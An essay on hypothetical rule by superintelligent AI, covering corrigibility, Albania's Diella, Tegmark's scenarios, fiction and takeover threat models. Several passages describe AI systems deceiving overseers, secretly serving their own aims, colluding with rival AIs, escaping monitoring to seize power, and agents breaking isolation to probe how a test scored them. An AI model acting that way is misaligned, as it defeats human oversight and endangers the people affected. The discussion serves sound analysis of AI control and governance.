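# Government by superintelligent machines: scenarios, control and the distribution of goods

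## What it would mean for a superintelligent machine to govern

Government by superintelligent machines is a hypothetical form of society in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than people run economic and political life. No such society exists, though governments have long given some of their work to computers. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Alexander Kharkevich proposed a computer network to steer the national economy, Chile built a decision-support network for its economy between 1971 and 1973, and tax agencies have spent decades automating work that follows fixed rules. In his 2006 book *Virtual Migration*, A. Aneesh developed the idea of algocracy, or rule by algorithms, to distinguish control through program code from control through offices and laws or through market prices. Some philosophers now reserve the word for a system that rules by its own judgement of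 justice, whatever the public prefers.

### Capability, alignment and corrigibility

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A single system could keep a hospital's accounts, order its drugs and answer its letters, and with a robot body it could wheel patients to the operating theatre. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes OpenAI's slightly stricter definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

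A superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would diagnose better than the best physician, and also negotiate the hospital's contracts, design its medicines and draft health law better than the best people in those fields. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses the word more loosely, for AI agents that generally outperform people at cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, which is close to OpenAI's idea of AGI. The difference matters a good deal for government. Officials can probably still check the work of a machine slightly better than they are, but they may not be able to tell whether a decision by a far better machine is brilliant or disastrous.

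A system's capability, however great, does not determine its goals. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers or users intend. If a hospital tells a system to shorten the waiting list, an aligned system gets patients treated sooner, while a misaligned one might delete names from the list. The definition refers to designers and users, so a system can be perfectly aligned with a hospital's owners and still treat its patients badly.

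Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it, limit it and shut it down. If staff order the waiting-list system to stop halfway through a reorganisation, a corrigible system stops, even if it calculates that carrying on would be better. A system can be aligned or corrigible without being both. People have a chance to repair a misaligned system if it accepts correction, but a system that resists correction is safe only if its designers got its goals right the first time.

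### Four degrees of delegation

A government can hand over more or less of a decision:

1. Advice: the machine recommends, and people decide.
2. Administration: people make the rules, and the machine applies them to cases.
3. Revocable rule: the machine issues binding decisions, and people can overturn them or withdraw its mandate.
4. Irrevocable rule: the machine decides, and no one is able to revoke what it decides.

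Suppose a region has ten free intensive-care beds and sixteen patients whose doctors have requested one. If the machine only advises, it estimates how much a bed would raise each patient's chance of survival and gives a ranked list to the physician on duty, who may follow, reorder or reject it. But the physician has only a few minutes to consider sixteen patients, which leaves little time to question the ranking. A physician who signs every list unread is no longer deciding who gets a bed, even though the machine is still an adviser under the hospital's rules.

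Under administration, the health ministry has already decided that beds go to the patients whose chance of survival rises most. The machine ranks the sixteen and assigns the ten beds. But the ministry must also specify whether to measure survival by the chance of leaving hospital alive or by expected years of life. Suppose a bed raises Anna's chance of leaving hospital alive from 20% to 70%, but her other illnesses would leave her about two years to live. The same bed raises Ben's chance from 50% to 80%, and he could expect another twenty years. Anna comes first by chance of survival, with a gain of 50 percentage points against Ben's 30, but Ben comes first by expected years of life, with a gain of six years (0.3 × 20) against Anna's one (0.5 × 2). If the ministry has not specified the measure, the machine or its programmers will decide who gets the bed by choosing one.

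Rules always leave gaps, and administrators who fill them are therefore making law to some extent. Kolt describes the same shift across a whole legal system. AI agents become subjects of law when they comply with it or break it, consumers of law when they sign contracts or go to court, and producers and enforcers of law when they write, interpret and administer it. Producing and enforcing law amounts to governing, and an agent that only interprets law has already begun to govern. Kolt also points out a problem with keeping AI agents in check by making them obey the law: agents that help to shape the law will also be shaping the rules that bind them.

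Under revocable rule, the machine also chooses the criterion for allocating beds. It may choose years of life, or a weighting that no ministry had considered, and its allocation takes effect without anyone's approval. A court, a minister or parliament can still overrule it, but a correction next month comes too late for the six patients without a bed, so people can really revoke only the policy. Even that requires someone who can recognise a bad allocation, staff who still know how to assign beds by hand, and a machine that accepts correction.

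Irrevocable rule might produce the same list for the same sixteen patients, and on an ordinary day nobody in the hospital could tell it from revocable rule. The difference appears only when people object and find that nothing they do changes the outcome. A constitution could forbid them to interfere, but rule can be irrevocable without such a law. If nobody remembers how to run the hospital without the machine, or if the machine resists shutdown, people may have a legal right to revoke its decisions but no practical way to use it. A machine that nobody can stop exercises irrevocable rule, however well it allocates beds.

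Machine rule is an arrangement in which an AI system makes binding decisions for a society, whether its rule is revocable or irrevocable. The term does not cover advice, nor does it cover administration as long as rules made by people actually decide the cases.

### People who rule by means of a machine

One way to tell whether a machine or a person governs is to ask whose change of mind would change the outcome. Suppose software allocates hospital beds, and a minister who can adjust its criteria in private adds a small bonus for members of the governing party. The software still calculates without error, but the allocation follows the minister's wishes, so the minister governs by means of a machine. The machine governs if the allocation would stay the same whatever any person wanted. A patient who loses a bed can't tell which is the case from the message on the screen, because it is the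 same in both.

For most of the history of computing, the programmer governed the machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote in 1976 that the programmer is "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". Kolt quotes this description and argues that it has only recently begun to be untrue, as programmers cede authority to agents that pursue complex goals on their own. Human control persists, though, and better alignment would strengthen it, because a machine that faithfully carries out its instructions gives more power to whoever issues them.

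The four degrees measure how much people have handed over, but not which people did so or which people could take it back. So a machine whose decisions "people" can revoke may answer to forty million voters or to one chief executive. A small group, or the machine itself, could gain the deciding position by several routes, from open seizure to gradual dependence, and theories of legitimate authority disagree about whether good results could ever justify their holding it.

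### Income, ownership and political power

Arguments about a fair machine-run society often fail to distinguish three things it would have to distribute: income, ownership and political power. Income is a flow of wages, dividends, state payments and services in kind, such as a free hospital bed. Ownership is title to the assets that produce income, such as data centres, robots, software, land and the hospital itself. Political power is the ability to change the rules, including those on who receives income and who may own what.

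Income, ownership of capital and control over capital can each be divided equally while the others remain extremely unequal. Every resident of a country might receive the same generous monthly payment while a single company owns all the machines and nobody votes. Incomes would be nearly equal, but residents would have no say if the company decided to halve the payment the next year. If each resident then received a share in the company that paid dividends but carried no vote, ownership would be equal in the sense that everyone had a right to the returns, but control over capital, the power to direct or stop the machines, would not change.

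A universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, provides income but does not determine ownership or political power. Conversely, citizens might keep full voting rights over a machine-run economy and use them to approve a very unequal distribution of income.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

No existing system meets the definition of superintelligence, but the strongest already work as agents. Kolt gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Code, which autonomously carries out software engineering that skilled engineers typically do. Other agents conduct market research and build product prototypes. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence, while other researchers doubt that AGI is feasible or even a useful goal. Kolt notes that AI systems can also draft legislation and constitutions, interpret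 contracts and write opinions like a judge's. Governments mostly use software for advice and administration. Stanford University researchers found that 45% of the US federal agencies they studied had experimented with AI and related tools by 2020. The US Department of Homeland Security ran a program called ATLAS over more than 16.5 million records of naturalised Americans to select cases for officers to review and decide. It flagged about 124,000, and a review can lead to loss of citizenship.

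### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government claimed to have gone furthest. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system named Diella. Diella had started earlier that year as a chatbot that helped people get official documents on e-Albania, the state's online portal. Its new task was public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and works. Procurement has long been a source of corruption scandals in Albania and an obstacle to its hopes of joining the European Union by 2030. Tirana Times, in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), described the job as overseeing all procurement contracts. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama went further, saying that Diella would manage and award every public tender, but his government gave no details of human oversight or protection against manipulation.

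Taken literally, that was a promise of revocable rule in one area of government. *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Digi24 report, relays Rama's case for it, which was that fair dealing is hard in a small country where everyone knows someone, while technology has no friends and fears no reprisals. In the same report, however, he describes a much smaller role, in which Diella processes data quickly and has no responsibility for governing or for final decisions.

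In practice, Diella has stayed closer to the smaller role, and for most of its first year it did not fill even that. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) found in February that Diella was technically still a chatbot, and quoted the IT expert Besmir Semanaj as saying that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In the court case, the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, was suing for €1 million because, she said, she had agreed only to the chatbot. Later in the year, Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reported Rama's announcement that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had cleared them, and that work on building the procurement system could now begin. In September 2026 the head of the public procurement agency still described the project as in development,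 according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Rama had by then set 2027 as the year for completing the reform, in a speech covered by NOA's *Rama* (2026).

AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella, also manages much of Albania's digital infrastructure. In December 2025 a court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País reported no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing, so the investigation is no evidence that the software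 failed. It does bear on Rama's argument about cousins, because the people who run the software still have relatives. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament whom Digi24 cites, warned that AI may become a black box that concentrates power if the institution running such tools lacks integrity.

Thirty-nine opposition deputies also asked the Constitutional Court to strike out parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It held that the decrees laid down no general rules that it could review, and that the deputies had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the judges called Diella a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently,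 and therefore not a minister. They added that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power remains accountable for everything done through AI. Institutions must also be able to suspend such a system if its data are at risk of manipulation, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck out the provisions as unconstitutional. The majority's reasoning leaves room for a machine to advise officials or carry out administration in their name, but seems to rule out one that awards contracts on its own authority.

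Rama has since moved in the same direction. Late in 2026 he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work beside Diella on procurement. In the same speech, quoted in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not stay closed on Diella's screen, and that anyone with concerns could follow it and check it by hand.

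## The main scenarios and what separates the good from the bad

Diella is a chatbot with a procurement system still to come, so we can learn little from it about life under a superintelligence, and writers have had to imagine such societies instead. A common starting point is *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of AI. One chapter sets out twelve possible futures. Tegmark wants readers to compare their attractions and drawbacks and think about which they would choose. He isn't predicting any of them, as SuperSummary's study guide to the book points out.

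### Tegmark's scenarios

Eight of the twelve futures are relevant to government by machines. In the other four, AIs wipe people out (conquerors), AIs replace people gently (descendants), people return to a pre-technological life (reversion), or people destroy themselves before any superintelligence exists (self-destruction).

The plainest case of machine rule is the benevolent dictator, an AI that openly runs society and enforces strict rules. According to *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), most people living under it think this is a good thing. Tegmark imagines that its programmers gave it the goal of working out what human flourishing is and then bringing it about. It divides the Earth into sectors with different laws, so a devout person can live where the AI enforces religious rules, while someone else spends the weekend in a hedonistic sector. In every sector, the AI forbids people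 to harm others, make weapons, evade surveillance or build a rival superintelligence. Disease, poverty and crime have disappeared, but some residents are still unhappy because they want more children than the AI allows, resent the surveillance or find their lives hollow. They can move to another sector, but they can't change the global rules.

In the libertarian utopia, people share the world with superintelligences, cyborgs and uploads (human minds copied into computers), and property rights keep the peace. Robots make goods very cheap, so land becomes the valuable asset. A farmer could lease one field to a machine-run business and live on the rent indefinitely. A neighbour who has no land and cannot sell his labour may starve. The farmer is not safe for long either, because a much cleverer business partner could trick him into signing the farm away.

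The egalitarian utopia abolishes private property and guarantees everyone an income. Robots can build whatever people want, and designs and software are free. According to Shortform's *How AI Could Make a Post-Scarcity Society Possible*, the income is high enough to buy anything a person could need, and productive jobs are almost impossible to find because people already get for free whatever a worker might sell. An income is odd in a society without property, and it presumably matters only for things that robots can't reproduce, such as a house on a particular beach. The scenario contains no superintelligence, and Tegmark worries that nothing stops someone from building one.

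A gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another one, with as little interference as possible in anything else. People govern themselves and have helper robots slightly less intelligent than they are, but technology never gets beyond that point. A protector god interferes more than a gatekeeper. It raises human happiness through small interventions and hides so well that many people doubt it exists, which preserves their feeling of being in control.

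In the enslaved god scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. SuperSummary quotes Tegmark as writing that "some AI researchers aim for" this by default. In a TED talk, reproduced in full in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he said that the wealth from the superintelligence would go to "whoever controls it", and he doubted that people are wise enough to handle so much power. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) adopts his list of scenarios and calls this one "our own hell or heaven", because the machine carries out the wishes of a human elite.

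The last two scenarios are bleak from the start. In the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive, and they feel like caged animals. In 1984, which Tegmark names after Orwell's novel, a human-led surveillance state bans the research that could lead to superintelligence.

Tegmark doesn't sort his scenarios by ownership or by whether people could reverse them, so the table's entries on those points are partly inferred from his descriptions.

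| Scenario | Who decides | Who owns the machines | How goods reach people | Can people change the arrangement? | Defect Tegmark finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | The AI | The AI, in effect | The AI provides them in every sector | No, though they can change sector | People have no active part in shaping their future |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads | Nobody | Free designs, robot production and a high basic income | Yes | Unstable, since someone may build a superintelligence |
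| Libertarian utopia | Each owner, over his or her own property | Private owners, including AIs | Sale, rent and gifts | Only as far as owners agree | Extreme inequality |
| Protector god | People, with secret interventions by the AI | People | The human economy, with hidden help | Their own institutions, but not the AI | The freedom is partly an illusion |
| Enslaved god | Whoever controls the AI | The same people | As the controllers choose | The controllers can; others may not be able to | The AI may break out, and power may corrupt its controllers |
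| Gatekeeper | People, on everything except superintelligence | Whoever people decide | However people decide | Yes, apart from the ban | Technological progress stops for good |
| Zookeeper | The AI | The AI | The AI supplies the necessities | No | People live in permanent confinement |
| 1984 | A human-led state | The state, or owners it tolerates | As the state allows | No | Total surveillance, and no superintelligence ever |

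The benevolent dictator and zookeeper scenarios have almost the same structure. In both, an AI makes the decisions and controls production, and people can't change the arrangement. Whether people live in comfort or in captivity depends entirely on the AI's goal. Even residents of the dictator's best sector therefore have no institution to protect them if that goal turns out to be slightly wrong.

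Five of the eight scenarios (benevolent dictator, protector god, enslaved god, gatekeeper and zookeeper) also assume that one AI has surpassed all the others. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of Tegmark's book, the economist Robin Hanson objects that technology has mostly advanced gradually, with the leading team usually only modestly ahead of the rest. If AI follows that pattern, a world of many competing systems is more likely than a single ruler, and the libertarian utopia would be the closest of Tegmark's scenarios. Tegmark's reply, in effect, is that AI could differ from earlier technologies because it can do the research that improves it. Once AIs match people at all tasks, further progress depends mainly on AIs and may be much faster than human research. He himself calls this possibility controversial.

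### Stories about who gets what

Novelists had written about most of these arrangements long before Tegmark listed them. Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found that each hope for AI comes with a matching fear. For example, the hope of a life without work comes with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope that machines will satisfy every desire comes with the fear that people will stop needing each other. In Dihal's account, control links each hope to its fear.

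E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes a society that distributes goods equally. People live underground in identical rooms and press buttons for free food, music, medicine and conversation, and nobody goes short. A Central Committee is nominally in charge, but no living person understands the Machine as a whole. When the music begins to jar and the air turns foul, residents complain, then get used to it. Eventually the Machine breaks down, and everyone who depends on it dies. Equal distribution does not protect them, because all their goods come from one source that they can no longer repair or replace.

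In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), humanoid robots arrive in a small town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do all the work, better than anyone in town, and forbid any activity that carries a risk. They treat anyone who remains unhappy with drugs or brain surgery. Goods are always abundant, but the robots decide what counts as a need, and they put safety above everything people might want to do with their time. The robots follow their directive faithfully, so the fault lies in its wording, and giving people more goods would not have helped the town.

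Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is more sympathetic to its machines and in some ways more disturbing. Four great computers coordinate the world economy, and officials act on their recommendations. Small errors appear: a steel surplus, a canal behind schedule, job losses at a food plant. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The people who lose their posts belong to a movement against the Machines, and the Machines are easing them out of influence because they calculate that humanity would suffer without machine guidance. Nobody starves or goes to prison. But a planner that assigns jobs and materials can remove its opponents through the ordinary work of allocation, without a police force, and it can do so while people still officially make every decision. (Whether a machine could actually calculate such a plan is a question about central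 planning.)

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, put superintelligent Minds in charge of huge ships and artificial worlds and present this as a good outcome. There is no money, and people get whatever they ask for. When concert seats are scarce in *Look to Windward* (2000), residents desperate to attend trade favours and come close to reinventing money. People can also leave. In the history behind *Consider Phlebas* (1987), those who oppose going to war split off and form their own society. But nobody could overpower the Minds, so Banks's utopia depends on their continuing to like people, and he largely asks the reader to accept that they do.

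Marshall Brain's "Manna" (2003) is the most useful of these stories on distribution because it puts the same technology in two societies. In the United States, a program called Manna directs fast-food workers minute by minute through headsets, and robots later replace them. A few owners take the proceeds. The government houses the unemployed in plain dormitories with free meals, and robots stop them from leaving the area. In Australia, similar robots belong to a project in which every resident holds a share and receives the same number of credits each week to spend on what the robots make. The narrator gets out of the dormitory only because his father bought shares for the family years before.

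Brain plainly wants readers to credit ownership with the difference between his two societies, but they also differ in freedom to leave and political power. The Americans are captives, while the Australians all came by choice and can shape the rules they live under. Residents of the good society also have implants that let the system take over the body of anyone about to commit violence, a feature that would look sinister in the bad one.

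### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario with two endings. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, relies on a system called Agent-4 for most of its AI research. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is close behind.

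In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5's advice is so good that officials come to depend on it, and Agent-5 gradually takes over the real decisions. Robot factories multiply, and people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. The American AI secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart under cover of a public peace treaty. By 2030 people are in the way of the machines' expansion, and the AI kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

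In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and then shuts it down, and OpenBrain builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence does what the committee wants. Basic income and foreign aid end poverty, even in poor countries. Wealth inequality still rises enormously, because people who held the right AI investments pull far ahead of everyone else. Even the richest of them have less power than the few people who control the AIs. The committee lets elections go ahead, but AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually hands its power to democratic institutions or uses the machines to keep it.

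| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Officials in name, then the AI | Elected governments, with a small committee controlling the AI |
| Who benefits | Almost everyone for a short time, then only the AI | Everyone to some degree, and AI investors and controllers by far the most |
| What people could still reverse | Nothing, once they depend on the AI | Possibly everything, if the committee gives up control |

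The two endings of AI 2027 would look much the same to someone living on a state payment in 2029. Both bring new medicines, astonishing growth and a comfortable income without work. Prosperity is therefore weak evidence about who is governing or how things will turn out. AI 2027 recommends neither ending. Its slowdown ending is a version of Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario in which a committee controls the superintelligence.

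### Changing one feature at a time

The stories each change several features at once, so comparing them doesn't show which feature causes the harm. A clearer test is to change one feature of the egalitarian utopia and keep the rest the same. We can assume that robots supply what people need, everyone has the same income, nobody owns the machines, residents can vote to change the rules, and anyone may move to another country that works the same way.

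The first change is in ownership. One company acquires all the robots, but goods and payments keep arriving as before, and residents may not notice for years. If they come to dislike the arrangement, they can vote to tax the company or take back the robots, so the society is less equal but still quite tolerable. It becomes a dystopia when the company can defeat the vote, perhaps by threatening to halt food deliveries on the eve of the election, because residents can then no longer reverse the change. A company that owned all the robots would probably be able to do this, so assuming that everything else stays the same understates the danger of this change more than that of the others.

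If people have their robots back but the borders are closed, again nobody loses any goods. Those who are content stay content, but a religious minority that dislikes the majority's way of life has nowhere to go. Tegmark puts great weight on the freedom to leave. In his TED talk he suggested that a friendly AI could build every kind of society, pious or hedonistic, and let people pick one. That would help the people who move, but it would restrain a bad ruler less than emigration does today, because a government with robots would not lose workers and taxpayers when people leave, as one that lives off human labour does. Leaving also requires a destination outside the ruler's reach, which moving to another sector under a benevolent dictator does not provide.

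Removing revocability changes the society even less visibly. Borders reopen, nobody owns the robots and the income is as generous as ever, but no vote can alter the rules. Suppose the payment formula gives adults and children the same amount and ignores disability. Residents who could change the rules could correct that within a year. If they can't, a disabled resident stays short of money for life, and so do disabled residents born after her. Lock-in is worrying because it prevents people from correcting this mistake and every later one, and over a long enough period some serious mistake is very likely.

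The egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence, so testing the effect of the machine's goal requires adding one and putting it in charge of the robots. If its goal is to supply what residents ask for, life goes on as before. If its goal is changed to keeping residents safe, the robots stop delivering wine, ladders and motorcycles, and the society begins to resemble Williamson's town, though incomes remain equal. Shortform's *Life 3.0* reports Tegmark's view that humanity's fate depends on the goal a superintelligence adopts. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, bases two of its five futures on the same contrast. In "Singularia", AIs act like benevolent gods and provide unlimited abundance; in "Paperclipalypse", equally capable AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, who die out.

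Of the four changes, only the change of goal ruins the utopia directly. The others don't interrupt the supply of goods, but they make people dependent on somebody's continued good behaviour. A bad goal and irrevocable rule are far worse together than either is separately, because a ban on ladders that residents could have ended within a week by switching the machine off would instead last as long as the machine does. This is a strong reason to keep the machine corrigible.

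However, people who can revoke a machine's mandate can also redirect it, and a majority might vote to end payments to an unpopular minority that the machine had treated fairly. Tegmark's doubts about the enslaved god concern this kind of human control. The Culture's citizens do very well under Minds they cannot remove, but having everything they want doesn't settle whether they are dominated. Banks also wrote the Minds to be kind, while a real society would have to find out whether its machines were.

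### What people say they prefer

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take an online questionnaire that accompanied the book and asked which future they wanted. The egalitarian utopia was the most popular scenario, according to SuperSummary. Tegmark said in his TED talk that most people polled wanted superintelligence, and that they agreed most about spreading life into the cosmos and much less about who should be in charge.

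These results seem inconsistent, because the favourite scenario, the egalitarian utopia, has no superintelligence in it. Supporters of superintelligence may have split their votes among several other scenarios. Respondents may also not have realised that the egalitarian utopia excludes superintelligence. The survey page directed them to Conn's one-line descriptions, and the one for this scenario mentions humans, cyborgs, uploads, the abolition of property and a guaranteed income, but doesn't say that there is no superintelligence. People who chose it may simply have liked equality and peace. Respondents were also volunteers interested in the book or its subject, so their preferences don't represent public opinion, however many of them there were.

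Better samples exist for narrower questions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 randomly selected American adults, interviewed online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) draws on that survey and reports that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI development. This doesn't show which of Tegmark's societies they would choose. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* promotes a ban on superintelligence together with controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. That would be close to the technology of the egalitarian utopia, with human governments acting as the gatekeeper.

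Americans seem less keen on the life of leisure that usually comes with it. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports polling in which respondents wanted the gains from AI shared broadly but preferred a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. Younger people and non-voters were more inclined than others to welcome a world where AI does most of the work and people pursue their interests, but fewer than 30% of them did. Tegmark thinks people are too attached to jobs. In an interview for Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), he said that jobs provide income, purpose and social connection, but that people can have all three without a job, as children already do.

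## Who would control the machine, or be controlled by it

People's preferences about these futures will count only if somebody has to take notice of them. Rulers have usually had to take some notice, because they need people to fight for them, work for them and pay taxes. A ruler whose machines could do all of that would need far fewer people, perhaps none. Control over a superintelligence therefore depends both on who gives it orders and on who could still stop it by refusing to cooperate. There are five main possibilities: a small group could rule through AI, a state could do so, a machine could take power itself, people could gradually hand over power without ever deciding to, or power could stay spread among many holders.

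### A small group

Coups have always needed collaborators, who can refuse to take part. In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without needing many people's help. A head of state or a chief executive could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Developers could also build in secret loyalties, so that the systems pass every test and work normally until a conspirator calls on them. Even without disloyal systems, a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan strategy, hack their opponents and design weapons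 that nobody else could match.

Suppose four people at a leading AI company secretly train a model to obey them above all other users. The army buys it to fly drones, the tax office to process returns and the grid operator to balance supply. It works perfectly for two years. The four then need no soldiers of their own, because the army's drones already obey them. Until then, they have to hide the model's loyalty from colleagues, outside auditors and the army's testers. This is easier if AI systems do most of the work of training the next model, because fewer people are watching.

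If the coup succeeds, the four decide who gets what by instructing the machines that make and deliver goods. They might be generous, but no court or union could hold them to a promise. Nobody is known to have tried such a coup, so the case for taking it seriously rests on argument. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to take three measures, each of which would restore people or machines that can refuse orders: train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

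### A state

A government already has courts, police and a tax office, and most of its citizens accept its authority. But it may lack the machine, which today belongs to companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes an unlikely worst case in which governments and AI companies merge. Governments that want growth and fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. This advantage helps the companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. They become so important to national security that governments make them partners in the security state. The AI sector could then cripple a foreign country, or a firm it disliked, by cutting off access to critical software. This scenario requires that advanced AI stay expensive and that the leading companies keep well ahead of their competitors.

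A state must also overcome resistance from its own staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian government needs people to run its police and army. These people come from the general population, so the government can't treat that population too badly, and individual officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. An automated force would have no such ties. AI surveillance might also let the state break up a protest before it gathers.

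The treasury would then allocate goods, and citizens would influence it through elections, if at all. A democratic state could use a superintelligence and stay democratic as long as control belongs to an office and passes to whoever wins the next election. If a president loses the vote but keeps control of the machine, a small group is in charge again.

### A machine

Those who expect a machine to take power usually reason that almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no interference. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with all the world's computers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues on this basis that disempowering humanity would serve a wide range of unintended goals, so a misaligned AGI would have a strong incentive to do it.

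A critic can reply that moderate power is enough for most goals. For example, a system that manages hospital beds gains little by commanding an army. *Misalignment or misuse?* doubts that the extra benefit of massive power would be too small to matter. However, it claims only that the argument is credible on current research, not established.

To take over, a machine would have to escape its developers' monitoring, acquire computers they could not switch off, and get physical work done by robots or by people it had paid or deceived. It would also have to defeat or win over rival AI systems. There is some evidence on the early steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*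 (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scoring them. This modest goal was enough to produce coordination and a break-in, though that is still very far from holding power over a society.

A machine might gain power without fighting. Carvalho retells "When the Yogurt Took Over", a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt tells the American government how to eliminate the national debt. The government fails to follow the instructions exactly, the economy collapses, and the yogurt receives supreme executive power in return for a rescue plan. Carvalho thinks the yogurt is best understood as a future human elite, but the bargain would work equally well for a machine.

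Once in power, the machine would allocate goods to people only as its goal required. Alignment would prevent this but would also give any small group or government a more dependable tool. *Misalignment or misuse?* therefore treats alignment as a dilemma, but allows that people could, with luck, escape both dangers.

### People hand power over without deciding to

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a plot or a misaligned machine. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI replaces that work, the second reason disappears, and deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike has no effect when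 nobody needs the strikers' work.

Competition drives the change. Suppose one supermarket chain lets an AI system choose suppliers and set prices, while its rival keeps human buyers who take a week over decisions that the system makes in a minute. The rival loses customers and eventually dismisses its buyers or closes. Human influence over the food supply shrinks, though nobody at either chain wanted that. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, which compete with each other, and on artists and friends, who compete with tireless, patient software.

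In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. The economy is therefore mostly people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues trace how that link, and similar ones in culture and the state, might weaken:

| System | What ties it to people now | How AI could loosen the tie | Milder result | Extreme result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
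| Economy | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell | AI does the work and makes more of the spending decisions | People live well, but most economic activity serves other ends | AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create, select and pass on ideas | Human art flourishes but has little influence | Ideologies that harm people spread without needing human followers |
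| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI profits supply the taxes, and machines do the policing and paperwork | Elections continue but change little | The state treats citizens as a nuisance, under laws they can't understand |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, would shift the problem from one to the other. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes, much as governments funded by oil revenue can ignore the public. It is unclear whether owners and governments would keep paying people in that position, and so how long such a society could last.

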